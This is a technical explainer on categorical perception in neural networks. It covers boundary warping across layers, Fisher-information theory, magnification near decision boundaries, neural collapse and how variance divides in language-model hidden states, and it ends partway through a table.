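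Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal then used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They made a continuum of 16 images from a 4 to a 9, two digits that classifiers often confuse. In an untrained network with two hidden layers, the distances between neighbouring images were roughly equal. After the network was trained to classify all ten digits, the distances peaked where its classification changed from 4 to 9. The second hidden layer was more categorical than the first.

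The average over the 1,650 digit continua showed the same pattern. In a network with three hidden layers, every layer had a peak at the boundary, and the peak grew from the first layer to the third.

### Early and late layers

Photographs produced a sharper contrast between layers. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a convolutional network on a collection of 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and it classified about 95% of the test images correctly. They tested its representations on two loops of computer-generated morphs, one showing close-ups of faces and the other whole bodies. Each loop changed from a dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog. Two of these four transitions cross the category boundary and two stay within a category.

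In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images were far apart only where the animal changed. The last convolutional layers also had a clear peak there, but they still registered differences between two dogs or two cats. The first layers had no clear peak at the boundary, and their largest response was to the tongue from the earlier example. How categorical the network's perception appears therefore depends on which layer is measured.

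For a harder task, they used VGG16, a 2014 network with 16 layers of weights that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. They calculated the categoricality index for each layer instead of making continua. With random weights, the index was flat across the layers. In the trained network, the index was close to the untrained level in the first layers, rose through the middle layers, and was highest in the last two hidden layers.

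This is weaker evidence for warping than the digit and animal morphs, because the index doesn't compare equal physical steps. The comparison with random weights shows that training made the layers more categorical, but not that distances grew specifically at the boundaries.

The type of layer matters as well as its depth. VGG16's last two hidden layers are dense, meaning each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. In a digit classifier made only of dense layers, even the first hidden layer scored higher than an untrained one. It also scored higher than the convolutional layers of another digit classifier, whose first layer was no more categorical than before training. The lack of an effect in early layers is therefore partly due to convolutional architecture.

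Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained these digit networks with dropout, which adds random noise to the activations, and used more of it in the deeper layers. The heavier dropout could have caused the index to increase with depth, so they trained the networks again without dropout. The index still rose from layer to layer, though slightly less steeply.

They compare this increase with brain recordings. In 2013, Bidelman and colleagues played people a continuum of vowels and found that activity in the brainstem, an early stage of hearing, followed the changes in the sound, while later activity in the cortex followed the categories. Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort morphed images of cats and dogs and found stronger category effects in the prefrontal cortex than in the inferior temporal cortex, which comes earlier in the visual pathway. These comparisons support the general pattern,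 although a layer in a classifier has no exact counterpart in the brain.

### Were the steps even?

The digit and animal experiments depend on generated images, and the steps between those images might be uneven. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal calculated the pixel distances for both animal loops and a few of the digit continua. This control worked well for the animals, because the late layers had peaks that the pixel distances did not explain.

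The paper does not report an average pixel curve for the 1,650 digit continua, but two other findings make it unlikely that a sudden change in the images explains the whole peak. The untrained network received the same 4-to-9 images as the trained one, but its distances were fairly flat. A sudden change in the images should also be clearest in the layer nearest the input, but the peak was largest in the deepest layer.

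Pixel distance can miss the change that matters most. Closing the gap at the top of a 4 alters few pixels but makes the digit look much more like a 9. If a morph closed the gap in a single step, the pixel distances could stay even while the shape changed abruptly. An untrained network might not reveal the abrupt change either, because nothing makes it more sensitive to that gap than to any other small patch. A trained network would respond strongly, so the peak at the category boundary would overstate the warping.

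Training networks on the same images with different labels would be a better test. One network could learn to recognise all ten digits, and another only to sort them into odd and even. If the labels cause the warping, both networks should have a peak between 4 and 9, but only the first should have one between 3 and 5. If both had a peak between 3 and 5, the images would be the more likely cause. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did not run this comparison. Tijsseling and Harnad's experiment with L-shaped figures comes closest, but it used a much smaller network.

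### Evidence from newer work

In 2025 Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal returned to Gaussian categories and MNIST with a more exact measure of how sharply a layer's activity changes with its input. They had previously used cosine distance because this measure is hard to calculate in deep networks. The new results supported cosine distance as a substitute, which makes the earlier measurements more credible, though the evidence still comes from the same researchers and the same digits.

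These classifiers are small or old by current standards. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information from all of them in each layer. *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (2025) claims to have found categorical perception in such networks. Even if the effect is present, it may not grow with depth as it does in convolutional networks, because a vision transformer can use information from the whole animal from the start, while a convolutional network's first layers can respond only to small areas such as the tongue.

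## Why does learning to classify have this effect?

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume that the network's activations are slightly noisy and derive the stretching at category boundaries from the quantity that training minimises. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) do not make that assumption in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*. They measure how much a network enlarges small regions of its input space before and after training.

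### From cross-entropy to information

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each category, and training reduces the cross-entropy of these probabilities. For one stimulus, the cross-entropy is −ln *g*, where *g* is the probability the network gave to the correct category. It is 0 if *g* is 1, 0.69 if *g* is 0.5, and 4.6 if *g* is 0.01.

If the categories overlap, the average cross-entropy can't reach zero. For the last section's two overlapping bell curves (equally common, centred on −0.5 and 0.5, standard deviation 0.5), a network that always gave both categories 50% would average 0.693. A network that gave the exact probabilities would still average 0.356, because many of the stimuli are ambiguous. This floor depends only on the stimuli, so training can reduce only the excess above it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal split the excess into two costs:

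$$\text{excess} = \underbrace{I[Y,S] - I[Y,R]}_{\text{coding}} + \underbrace{\big\langle D_{KL}\big(P(Y|r)\,\|\,g(Y|r)\big)\big\rangle}_{\text{decoding}}.$$

*Y* is the category, *S* is the stimulus, and *R* is the activity of the last hidden layer, the coding layer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. In the example, seeing the stimulus reduces the uncertainty about its category from 0.693 to 0.356, so *I*[*Y*,*S*] is 0.337.

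The decoding cost measures how far the network's outputs are from the best probabilities computable from the coding layer's activations. (*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the angle brackets stand for an average.) The coding cost is the information about the category that the network loses on the way to the coding layer. It is never negative, because processing can't create information about the category that was absent from the stimulus. Minimising average cross-entropy thus implies maximising the information that the coding layer carries about the category.

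Warping doesn't follow yet. In the example, the probability that a stimulus *x* belongs to the right-hand category is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}},$$

the logistic function of 4*x*. A network could output exactly this probability by copying *x* into a hidden unit, multiplying it by 4 and applying the logistic function. Its hidden layer would be evenly spaced, and no network could have a lower average cross-entropy.

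### What noise costs

The argument for warping needs noise. Suppose that the same stimulus produces slightly different activations each time, so that the output layer can recover *x* only with some error ε. The network then outputs the category probabilities for *x* + ε instead of *x*. How much this matters depends on how fast the probabilities change with *x*. The categorical Fisher information measures this:

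$$F_{\text{cat}}(x) = \sum_y \frac{P'(y|x)^2}{P(y|x)},$$

where *P*′ is the slope of a category's probability. A small error ε adds about ½*F*<sub>cat</sub>(*x*)ε² to the cross-entropy.

How large the errors are depends on the layer. The neural Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of a layer's activity changes with the stimulus:

$$F_{\text{code}}(x) = \int P(r|x)\left[\frac{\partial \ln P(r|x)}{\partial x}\right]^2 dr.$$

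A result in statistics called the Cramér-Rao bound states that no unbiased estimate of *x* from the activations can have a variance below 1/*F*<sub>code</sub>(*x*). Replacing ε² with this minimum gives a cost of ½*F*<sub>cat</sub>/*F*<sub>code</sub> at each stimulus. The average over stimuli is

$$\text{cost of noise} = \Big\langle \frac{F_{\text{cat}}(x)}{2\,F_{\text{code}}(x)} \Big\rangle,$$

where each stimulus counts in proportion to how common it is, *p*(*x*). This is a shortcut. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal obtain the formula by expanding the mutual information for a layer with very many units, in which the noise largely averages out. For a single unit with a little noise they get the same formula, except that a constant multiplies the cost if the noise isn't Gaussian.

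The formula shows why sensitivity is most useful where category membership is uncertain. Far inside a category, *F*<sub>cat</sub> is close to zero, so imprecise encoding of the stimulus barely changes the category probabilities, but near the boundary the same imprecision changes them a lot. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the intuition by separating two sources of error, the overlap between categories and the noise in the units. The overlap can't be removed, so it is best to keep the noise low where the overlap already causes most of the confusion.

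*F*<sub>code</sub> is closely related to the distances in earlier sections. If each unit has an average activation *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

$$F_{\text{code}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i f_i'(x)^2.$$

For a small step δ*x*, the quantity |δ*x*|√*F*<sub>code</sub> is then the Euclidean distance between the two average representations, divided by the noise. It is also the standard psychological measure of discriminability, *d*′, for an observer who makes the best possible use of the activations:

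$$d' = |\delta x|\sqrt{F_{\text{code}}(x)}.$$

This partly answers the objection that the distance between activations does not measure discrimination. With a known amount of noise, the distance determines how well an ideal observer of that layer could tell two stimuli apart. The network's later layers may not tell them apart as well.

### Two overlapping categories

The slope of the logistic function of 4*x* is 4*P*(1 − *P*). Putting it into the formula for *F*<sub>cat</sub> gives 16*P*(1 − *P*) for the two categories in the example.

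| Stimulus *x* | Probability of right-hand category | Change in probability if *x* is 0.1 higher | *F*<sub>cat</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 0.099 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 (centre of category) | 0.88 | 0.036 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.28 |

Suppose that training makes *F*<sub>code</sub> proportional to *F*<sub>cat</sub>. Discriminability is proportional to the square root of *F*<sub>code</sub>, so it is √(4/0.28), or about 3.8, times higher at the boundary than at *x* = 1. If two stimuli near the boundary have a *d*′ of 1, an ideal observer can tell which is further to the right 76% of the time. For two stimuli the same distance apart near *x* = 1, the observer is right 57% of the time.

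The cost also depends on how many stimuli fall near the boundary. If the standard deviations were 0.1 instead of 0.5, *F*<sub>cat</sub> would be 2,500 at the boundary, but stimuli there would be so rare that the boundary would contribute about 50 times less to the cost. Warping would then barely reduce the cost. This agrees with Tijsseling and Harnad's expectation that learning to tell apples from cars should not change how they look.

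### Limits on the code

The cost formula alone doesn't imply warping either. A network could make *F*<sub>code</sub> enormous everywhere, and this would eliminate the cost without making the boundary any different from the rest of the scale. Warping is optimal only if sensitivity is limited and more of it in one place means less in another.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal obtain *F*<sub>code</sub> = *F*<sub>cat</sub> under a limit in the style of the Information Bottleneck, an approach introduced by Tishby, Pereira and Bialek. In this approach, a layer should keep the information about the category while carrying as little information as possible about the stimulus. With little noise, the information about the stimulus grows with the average of ln *F*<sub>code</sub>, so this is the quantity to limit. Other limits lead to different codes. Minimising the cost formula for the example gives:

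| What is limited | Best *F*<sub>code</sub> | Discriminability at 0 relative to *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ln *F*<sub>code</sub> | proportional to *F*<sub>cat</sub> | 3.8 |
| Average of *F*<sub>code</sub> | proportional to √*F*<sub>cat</sub> | 1.9 |
| Total rise in one unit's activation, with constant noise | proportional to (*p F*<sub>cat</sub>)<sup>2/3</sup> | 3.0 |
| *F*<sub>code</sub> at each point separately | the same everywhere | 1.0 |

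Whether a given code helps can depend on which limit is chosen. If the average of *F*<sub>code</sub> is fixed, making *F*<sub>code</sub> proportional to *F*<sub>cat</sub> gives exactly the same loss as an evenly sensitive code. It adds so much sensitivity at the boundary that the greater loss elsewhere cancels the benefit. Only the milder square-root code gives a smaller loss.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe warping as a necessary outcome of efficient learning. The last row of the table shows that this holds only if a steeper response in one place requires a flatter response elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for units whose activations range from 0 to 1, because such a unit can rise by at most 1 in total, and a steep rise at the boundary leaves less for other places. Units without an upper limit don't have this constraint, although penalties on large weights and limited training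 time may have a similar effect.

The theory's dependence on noise is a more serious difficulty, because most networks are deterministic when in use. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal give dropout, which adds noise during training, as one reason to think the theory applies to machine learning. But the digit classifiers in the last section became more categorical even without dropout, and so did the small networks of the 1990s, which had no added noise. Something besides protection from noise must contribute. One possible explanation is that the training labels are all-or-nothing, so a network can keep lowering its loss by making its outputs change more steeply between the training examples.

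### Deep networks

The original version of the theory, published in 2008, modelled a brain-like system with one coding layer and a known scale of stimuli. A photograph has thousands of pixel values and no such scale. In 2025, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal extended the theory to networks with many layers by assuming that a stimulus's category depends on a small number of underlying features. They also assume that each layer's activity depends on the stimulus only through a few features **x**, far fewer than the layer has units. With matrices in place of the two Fisher informations, the result is

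$$I[Y,R] = I[Y,X] - \frac{1}{2}\int \mathrm{tr}\!\left(F_{\text{cat}}(\mathbf{x})\,F_{\text{code}}^{-1}(\mathbf{x})\right)p(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x}.$$

Training can increase the left-hand side in two ways. It can find features that say more about the category, which raises the first term on the right, or it can make the layer more sensitive to those features where the category is in doubt, which reduces the second. (The trace, tr, adds up the costs along the different directions.)

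Matrices are necessary because sensitivity now depends on direction. With two categories, the only direction that matters at any point is the one in which the category probabilities change fastest, which at the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. With *M* categories, at most *M* − 1 independent directions matter at any point, so a classifier of ten digits has no more than nine, however many pixels the images have. The theory therefore predicts stretching across a boundary but not along it. This matches the pattern of noise that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found in their earlier two-dimensional experiment.

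They tested the prediction with three bell-shaped categories in a plane, for which they could calculate both Fisher informations exactly. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units, with noise in the second. After training, the second layer was most sensitive at the boundaries between categories, particularly to changes perpendicular to them. Sensitivity to changes along the boundaries shrank relative to this during training, except where all three categories overlap and both directions matter. The match with *F*<sub>cat</sub> was qualitative, which is all that the theory predicts without a specific limit on the code.

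Warping increases with depth, as described in the last section, but a layer can't contain more information about the category than the layer before it. Later layers must therefore become more categorical by arranging that information differently or by losing other information about the stimulus.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST images and added noise to the second layer. They calculated *F*<sub>code</sub> along a morph of 31 images from a 4 to a 9 and averaged it over ten training runs. After training, *F*<sub>code</sub> peaked where the network's classification changed. A morph from a 1 to a 7 and a network with four hidden layers gave the same result. The responses of many individual units also changed most steeply in the transition region, so the peak reflects a change in many units at once. Cosine distance was almost exactly proportional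 to *F*<sub>code</sub>.

This confirms the location of the peak, but not the relation between the two Fisher informations. Nobody knows the true probability that an ambiguous digit is a 4, so there is no known *F*<sub>cat</sub> to compare with. The digits also fit the theory less well than the overlapping bell curves do, because few real digits lie halfway between a 4 and a 9, and rare stimuli contribute little to the cost function. The peak could result more from how the network fills the gap between its training examples than from protection against noise.

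The derivation can't resolve this question, because it uses the full distribution of stimuli and not a finite training set. On a finite set, the loss can keep falling after every example has the right label, which can lead to neural collapse, where each class shrinks towards a single point in the last layer. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal acknowledge this limitation but point out that their networks did learn from finite samples and still showed the predicted peak. They also note that correlated noise, which they did not simulate, would make *F*<sub>code</sub> much harder to calculate.

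### When the peak misses the boundary

It seems obvious that stretching should be greatest exactly at the boundary. The 2025 paper shows that this holds for two bell-shaped categories with the same spread, but not in general. For two categories,

$$F_{\text{cat}}(x) = P(x)\,\big(1-P(x)\big)\,L'(x)^2,$$

where *L* is the logarithm of the odds, ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)]. The product *P*(1 − *P*) is always greatest at the boundary, where both categories have a probability of one half. But if one category is more spread out than the other, the odds change at different speeds in different places. The slope *L*′ then pulls the peak towards the more variable category.

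Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal consider the shift typically small. In one of their examples, the categories are centred on −1 and 1 and have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. Solving for the two positions gives −0.09 for the boundary and 0.005 for the peak. *F*<sub>cat</sub> is only 4% higher at the peak than at the boundary, so the shift would not be noticeable in a noisy measurement.

In another of their examples, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak is at 0.81, a shift of more than a quarter of the distance between the category centres. *F*<sub>cat</sub> is 37% higher at the peak than at the boundary, and the more variable category has a probability of 72% at the peak.

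Finding the largest gap slightly to one side of the boundary is therefore not evidence against the theory, although a peak on the side of the less variable category would be harder to reconcile with it. The direction of the shift would be a good test, because explanations that depend only on a steep change in the output have no obvious reason to predict a shift toward the more variable category. The network experiments in the 2025 paper don't test this.

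### How a network magnifies its inputs

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues took their hypothesis from work on an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine, which separates two categories with the widest possible margin. In 1999 Amari and Wu proposed improving these classifiers by enlarging the space near their boundaries. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues asked whether neural networks learn to do the same without being designed to.

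Their measurements start from the metric that a layer induces on the network's inputs. If Φ<sub>i</sub>(**x**) is the activation of unit *i* for input **x**, the metric is the matrix

$$g_{\mu\nu}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \frac{\partial \Phi_i}{\partial x_\mu}\frac{\partial \Phi_i}{\partial x_\nu}.$$

The indices μ and ν run over the input values, such as pixels. The metric measures how far the layer's representation moves when the input changes by a tiny amount in any direction. The volume element, √(det *g*), combines all directions into one number, the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks a small region around **x**.

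For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units with activations 3*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>/2. A square of inputs with sides of 0.1 becomes a rectangle of 0.3 by 0.05. Its area grows from 0.01 to 0.015, so the volume element is 1.5. It is the same everywhere in this network but varies in a network with curved responses, where the hypothesis is that after training it is largest near decision boundaries.

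Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that before training, when the weights are random and Gaussian, the volume element of a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer depends only on an input's distance from the origin. It therefore can't single out a category boundary unless the categories also depend on that distance. Networks of finite width follow this pattern more closely as they get wider.

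Even with this symmetry, an untrained network's volume element can vary along the path between two images. In a random network with one common S-shaped activation function, the volume element decreases with distance from the origin. The average of two images is usually closer to the origin than either image. If the two images are at right angles and equally far from the origin, their average is only 0.71 times as far. The random network would therefore enlarge the middle of the path more than the ends, which is another reason to compare trained networks with untrained ones, as Zavatone-Veth and colleagues did.

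They could not prove in general that training magnifies areas near boundaries. The one case they solved exactly is a very wide network trained on a single example, which they describe as far removed from realistic networks. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments.

In the simplest experiments, networks learned to separate points above a wavy line from points below it. The peaks in the volume element had no clear relation to the line at first, but lay close to it after training. In a network with three hidden layers, every hidden layer showed this pattern, and the contrast between magnified and unmagnified areas increased with depth.

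The team then trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on handwritten digits. They also trained ResNet-34, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. ResNet-34 reached about 92% accuracy on new images. Along straight paths between two images, the volume element was largest near the points where the classification changed. In planes through three images, it was largest near where several boundaries met.

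Magnification followed the network's own boundaries, whether or not they were correct. In a plane through three photographs of aircraft, the network classified some of the blends as ships, and the area near this false boundary was magnified. In a plane through three photographs of frogs, all classified correctly, there was no clear pattern. The frog images were also blends, so magnification should have appeared there too if blending alone caused it.

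The straight paths are still a weakness because they average pixels instead of morphing one object into another. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also measured the volume element on ambiguous digits produced by a generative network and found that it was larger on average than for clear digits. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to blends, although they call for a more rigorous test.

"Magnify" is a relative term here. On the digit task, the metric's values tended to shrink during training, and the volume elements became so small that the team plotted their logarithms. The volume element also fell for three photographs they examined closely. A trained network may therefore shrink most regions but shrink those near the boundaries less. In terms of categorical perception, this would be compression within categories more than stretching between them.

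The team also examined networks trained by self-supervised learning, which uses images without category labels. One method, Barlow Twins, trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph, while keeping the different features from duplicating each other. The team then trained a simple classifier on the finished features to find where category boundaries would lie, and found that the network had magnified the areas near them. They saw no clear pattern with another self-supervised method, SimCLR. They suggest that Euclidean measurements are unsuitable for SimCLR because it scales all representations to the same length. If so, the lack of a clear pattern may be due to the measure, but nobody has shown this yet. On current evidence, the effect of self-supervised training depends on the method.

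### Where the two accounts part

The two accounts measure nearly the same thing. If every unit has independent Gaussian noise of the same strength, the neural Fisher information is the induced metric divided by the variance of the noise:

$$F_{\text{code}}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{g(\mathbf{x})}{\sigma^2}.$$

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues don't need to specify any noise, which makes their measure easier to apply to ordinary networks. But without noise, they have no quantity that warping would reduce, so they don't derive why warping should happen.

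The volume element also discards direction. A layer that stretches the input fourfold across a boundary and shrinks it to a quarter along the boundary has a volume element of 1, the same as a layer that changes nothing. In the extreme case, the information-theoretic account predicts a volume element of zero. With two categories in a plane, a layer whose *F*<sub>code</sub> matched *F*<sub>cat</sub> exactly would ignore all movement along the boundary, so it would shrink every small region to zero area, whether or not the region was near the boundary. Trained networks keep some sensitivity in every direction, so this doesn't happen to them. But a test of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory should still measure stretching across the boundary, because magnification of area is only indirect evidence for it.

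At the false ship boundary, the magnification followed the network's mistaken category probabilities, whereas *F*<sub>cat</sub> is defined using the true ones. To allow for this, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal define a version of *F*<sub>cat</sub> from the network's outputs in an appendix. The two versions agree only when learning has been efficient.

An explanation based on the network's outputs also has a problem, because it makes warping almost automatic at the last step. In 2017 Nayebi and Ganguli measured how sensitive a classifier's output probabilities are to its input and found magnification near the boundaries between classes. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues remark that this must in some sense be true of any classifier that labels points correctly, since its outputs have to change there. Warping therefore gives us information beyond the classifier's accuracy only when it occurs in the hidden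 layers.

Very wide networks are the clearest exception to both accounts. Some learn in the "lazy regime", in which training hardly changes the hidden representations. Such a network can learn a task by adjusting its output weights, while its hidden layer keeps the symmetric metric it had at random initialisation. Learning to classify therefore doesn't always warp the hidden layers. The information-theoretic account assumes that training optimises the coding layer, and the experiments on magnification used networks whose hidden layers did change.

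It is also an open question whether warping makes a network better at classifying new stimuli. On the information-theoretic account, warping should help against noise in the stretched layer or after it. It can't remove errors already in the input, because the layer magnifies them too. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suggest that a network might overfit its geometry and become too sensitive to small changes in its input. They connect this with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

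## How tightly do members of a category cluster in classifiers and language models?

In many image classifiers, training eventually pulls the examples of each category almost to a single point in the last hidden layer. Language models don't reach this state. Most of the variation in their hidden states reflects the preceding text, and only a little reflects the category of the next word. Tight clustering is different from warping at a category boundary, and researchers measure the two on different inputs.

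### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed image classifiers through the late phase of training, after every training example has the right label, and found that the geometry of the last hidden layer becomes very simple. They describe this change, neural collapse, by four properties:

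1. The activations for each class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
2. Measured from the average of all activations (the global mean), the class means become equally long and form equal angles with one another, as large as possible.
3. The output layer's weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network gives each input the label of the nearest class mean.

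They also prove that the first two properties imply the other two if the output layer is optimal for the activations it receives.

To measure the first property, they compare the spread of activations around their class means with the spread of the class means around the global mean. If *h*<sub>i,c</sub> is the list of activations for example *i* of class *c*, μ<sub>c</sub> is the class mean and μ<sub>G</sub> is the global mean, the two spreads are

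$$\Sigma_W = \underset{i,c}{\mathrm{Ave}}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \underset{c}{\mathrm{Ave}}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top,$$

and the within-class scatter for *C* classes is

$$\text{scatter} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

The dagger marks a kind of matrix inverse that still works when the class means don't vary in every direction. Because the formula divides one spread by the other, doubling all the activations doesn't change the result. For the six sounds in the first section, the scatter is 0.15 in the evenly spaced layer and 0.0025 in the warped one. The scatter would be 0 if all the /ba/ sounds lay at one point and all the /da/ sounds at another.

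### Three classes, 120 degrees apart

The arrangement in the second property is a simplex equiangular tight frame. Its points are the columns of

$$M = \alpha\, U \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, **1** is a column of ones, α sets the size and *U* places the figure in the layer's space. With three classes, and leaving out α and *U*, the columns are (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). Each has a length of 1. The product of any two is −½, which is the cosine of 120°, so the three class means form an equilateral triangle around the global mean.

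For *C* classes the cosine of the angle is −1/(*C* − 1), so the angle is 96.4° for ten classes and just over 90° for a thousand. No larger equal angle is possible, because the squared length of the sum of *C* unit vectors, each pair separated by the same angle θ, is *C* + *C*(*C* − 1) cos θ, which can't be negative.

The 120° in the three-class case is weak evidence of learning. Three vectors of equal length that sum to zero must be 120° apart, and subtracting the global mean makes class means sum to zero if the classes are the same size. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If centred class means have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is −1/(*C* − 1), whatever the network has learned. For example, four class means at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an average cosine of −⅓, the same as a simplex, although some pairs are 90°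 apart and others 180°. Abrahao withdrew earlier claims about language models that relied on this average. Papyan and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring how far each pair's cosine was from the predicted value.

They trained three types of network on seven image collections, with equal numbers of training images per class. In all 21 combinations, the scatter fell and the class means moved towards a simplex. The networks used ordinary cross-entropy, not a loss function designed to separate classes more strongly. They also had no dropout, so protection against dropout noise can't explain the collapse.

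Papyan and colleagues believe that collapse improves accuracy on new images. Accuracy rose during the late phase in 18 of the 21 combinations, but the median gain was only about 0.35 percentage points, and accuracy fell in two of the three ImageNet networks. We also can't tell whether collapse caused the gains, because other properties of the networks were changing at the same time.

### Between the clusters

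The scatter and the angles describe training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the effect on these images in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, but reports that it doesn't hold on test images. New members of a class therefore aren't all mapped to the point where the training examples cluster.

Ambiguous inputs are further still from what collapse describes, because the training set may contain none. Suppose that ten images morph one class into another. Images 1 to 3 look like training examples of the first class and images 8 to 10 like examples of the second, but the network has never seen anything like the four in between. If the layer has collapsed completely, it might put images 1 to 3 at one point and images 8 to 10 at another point 10 units away. All three of these layers do so:

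| Distance between images | 1–2, 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 (boundary) | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9, 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Peak at the boundary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dip at the boundary | 0 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4 | 0 |

In each case, the training examples have zero scatter and the nearest class mean changes between images 5 and 6. Complete collapse guarantees stretching somewhere along the morph, since the layer has to cover the 10 units, but it doesn't determine where. The fourth property doesn't determine this either, because it gives the label for a known position in the layer, not the position of an ambiguous image. Collapse alone therefore doesn't imply the peaks that earlier experiments found on digit morphs, so those peaks are separate evidence.

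### When the class means form another shape

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, analyse modular addition, a task for which networks don't learn a simplex. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so with 97 positions numbered from 0, 96 + 3 is 2. Each of the 97 answers is a class, so neural collapse predicts a simplex in 96 dimensions, with about 90.6° between any two class means. In the trained network, the output weights instead lie on a circle in two dimensions, as do the representations of the numbers to be added. Neighbouring points on such a circle are only 3.7° apart.

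The proposed explanation is a trade-off between class separation and weight size. The simplex separates the classes better, but its advantage in cross-entropy stays bounded as the number of classes, *K*, grows. Training usually also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the simplex's extra penalty grows in proportion to *K*. The circle is therefore better overall once the strength of the penalty exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/*K*. A circle suffices here because adding numbers on a clock amounts to adding angles, whereas 97 unrelated kinds of object have no such structure. The proof that the points spread evenly around the circle assumes that the examples of each class have already collapsed, so it explains how the clusters are arranged but not how tight they are.

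Class labels are usually given to a network in one-hot encoding, a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) studies other encodings in a simplified model that uses squared error instead of cross-entropy and lets the last layer's activations take any values, as if the earlier layers were infinitely flexible. When the classes are of equal size, the activations for each class collapse to a point under every encoding, because nothing in the model distinguishes two examples with the same label.

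The arrangement of the class means is less robust. It depends on how strongly training penalises the biases, which are constants that the output layer adds to its sums. With one-hot labels and a weak penalty, the class means form a simplex even before centring. As the penalty grows, they approach right angles to one another. The two arrangements have the same shape and differ only in the position of the origin. For three classes, the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are 90° apart, but subtracting their average from each puts them 120° apart. This raises the cosine distances from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged, so two categories can seem to move apart in cosine distance just because the origin has shifted.

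The third property can fail completely. Rotating the labels rotates the best output weights but not the best activations, so the two no longer line up. Which encodings produce a simplex is still an open question.

### Where the variance lies in language models

A language model is also a classifier, because it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. But the same text can often continue in several ways, so the model's training error never reaches zero. Two passages that precede the same token may have little else in common.

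Abrahao measured how much of the variation in hidden states comes from these differences in context. The study covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It uses Wikipedia text and the hidden states from the layer before the last, grouped by the token that came next. An algorithm called k-means, which groups nearby points, then sorted the tokens into ten categories by their mean hidden states. The total variance is the sum of three parts:

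$$\underbrace{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{\sum_c n_c\lVert\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\rVert^2}_{\text{token identity}} + \underbrace{\sum_k N_k\lVert m_k-\mu_G\rVert^2}_{\text{category}}.$$

Token *c* occurs *n*<sub>c</sub> times, and the hidden states before it have mean μ<sub>c</sub> and variance σ<sub>c</sub>². Its category, *k*(*c*), has mean *m*<sub>k(c)</sub>, and *N*<sub>k</sub> is the number of occurrences of all tokens in category *k*. (Dividing everything by the total number of occurrences gives averages and leaves the shares unchanged.)

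As an example, suppose that a layer has a single unit and that each of four tokens occurs in two contexts:

| Next token | Activations | Mean for token | Mean for category |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 and 12 | 6 | 8 (nouns) |
| dog | 4 and 16 | 10 | 8 (nouns) |
| ran | 4 and 16 | 10 | 12 (verbs) |
| sat | 8 and 20 | 14 | 12 (verbs) |

Every activation is 6 from its token's mean, every token's mean is 2 from its category's mean, and both category means are 2 from the overall mean of 10. The average variance is therefore 36 + 4 + 4 = 44, of which context accounts for 82%, token identity for 9% and category for 9%. The shares in real models are similar:

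| Model | Context | Token identity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
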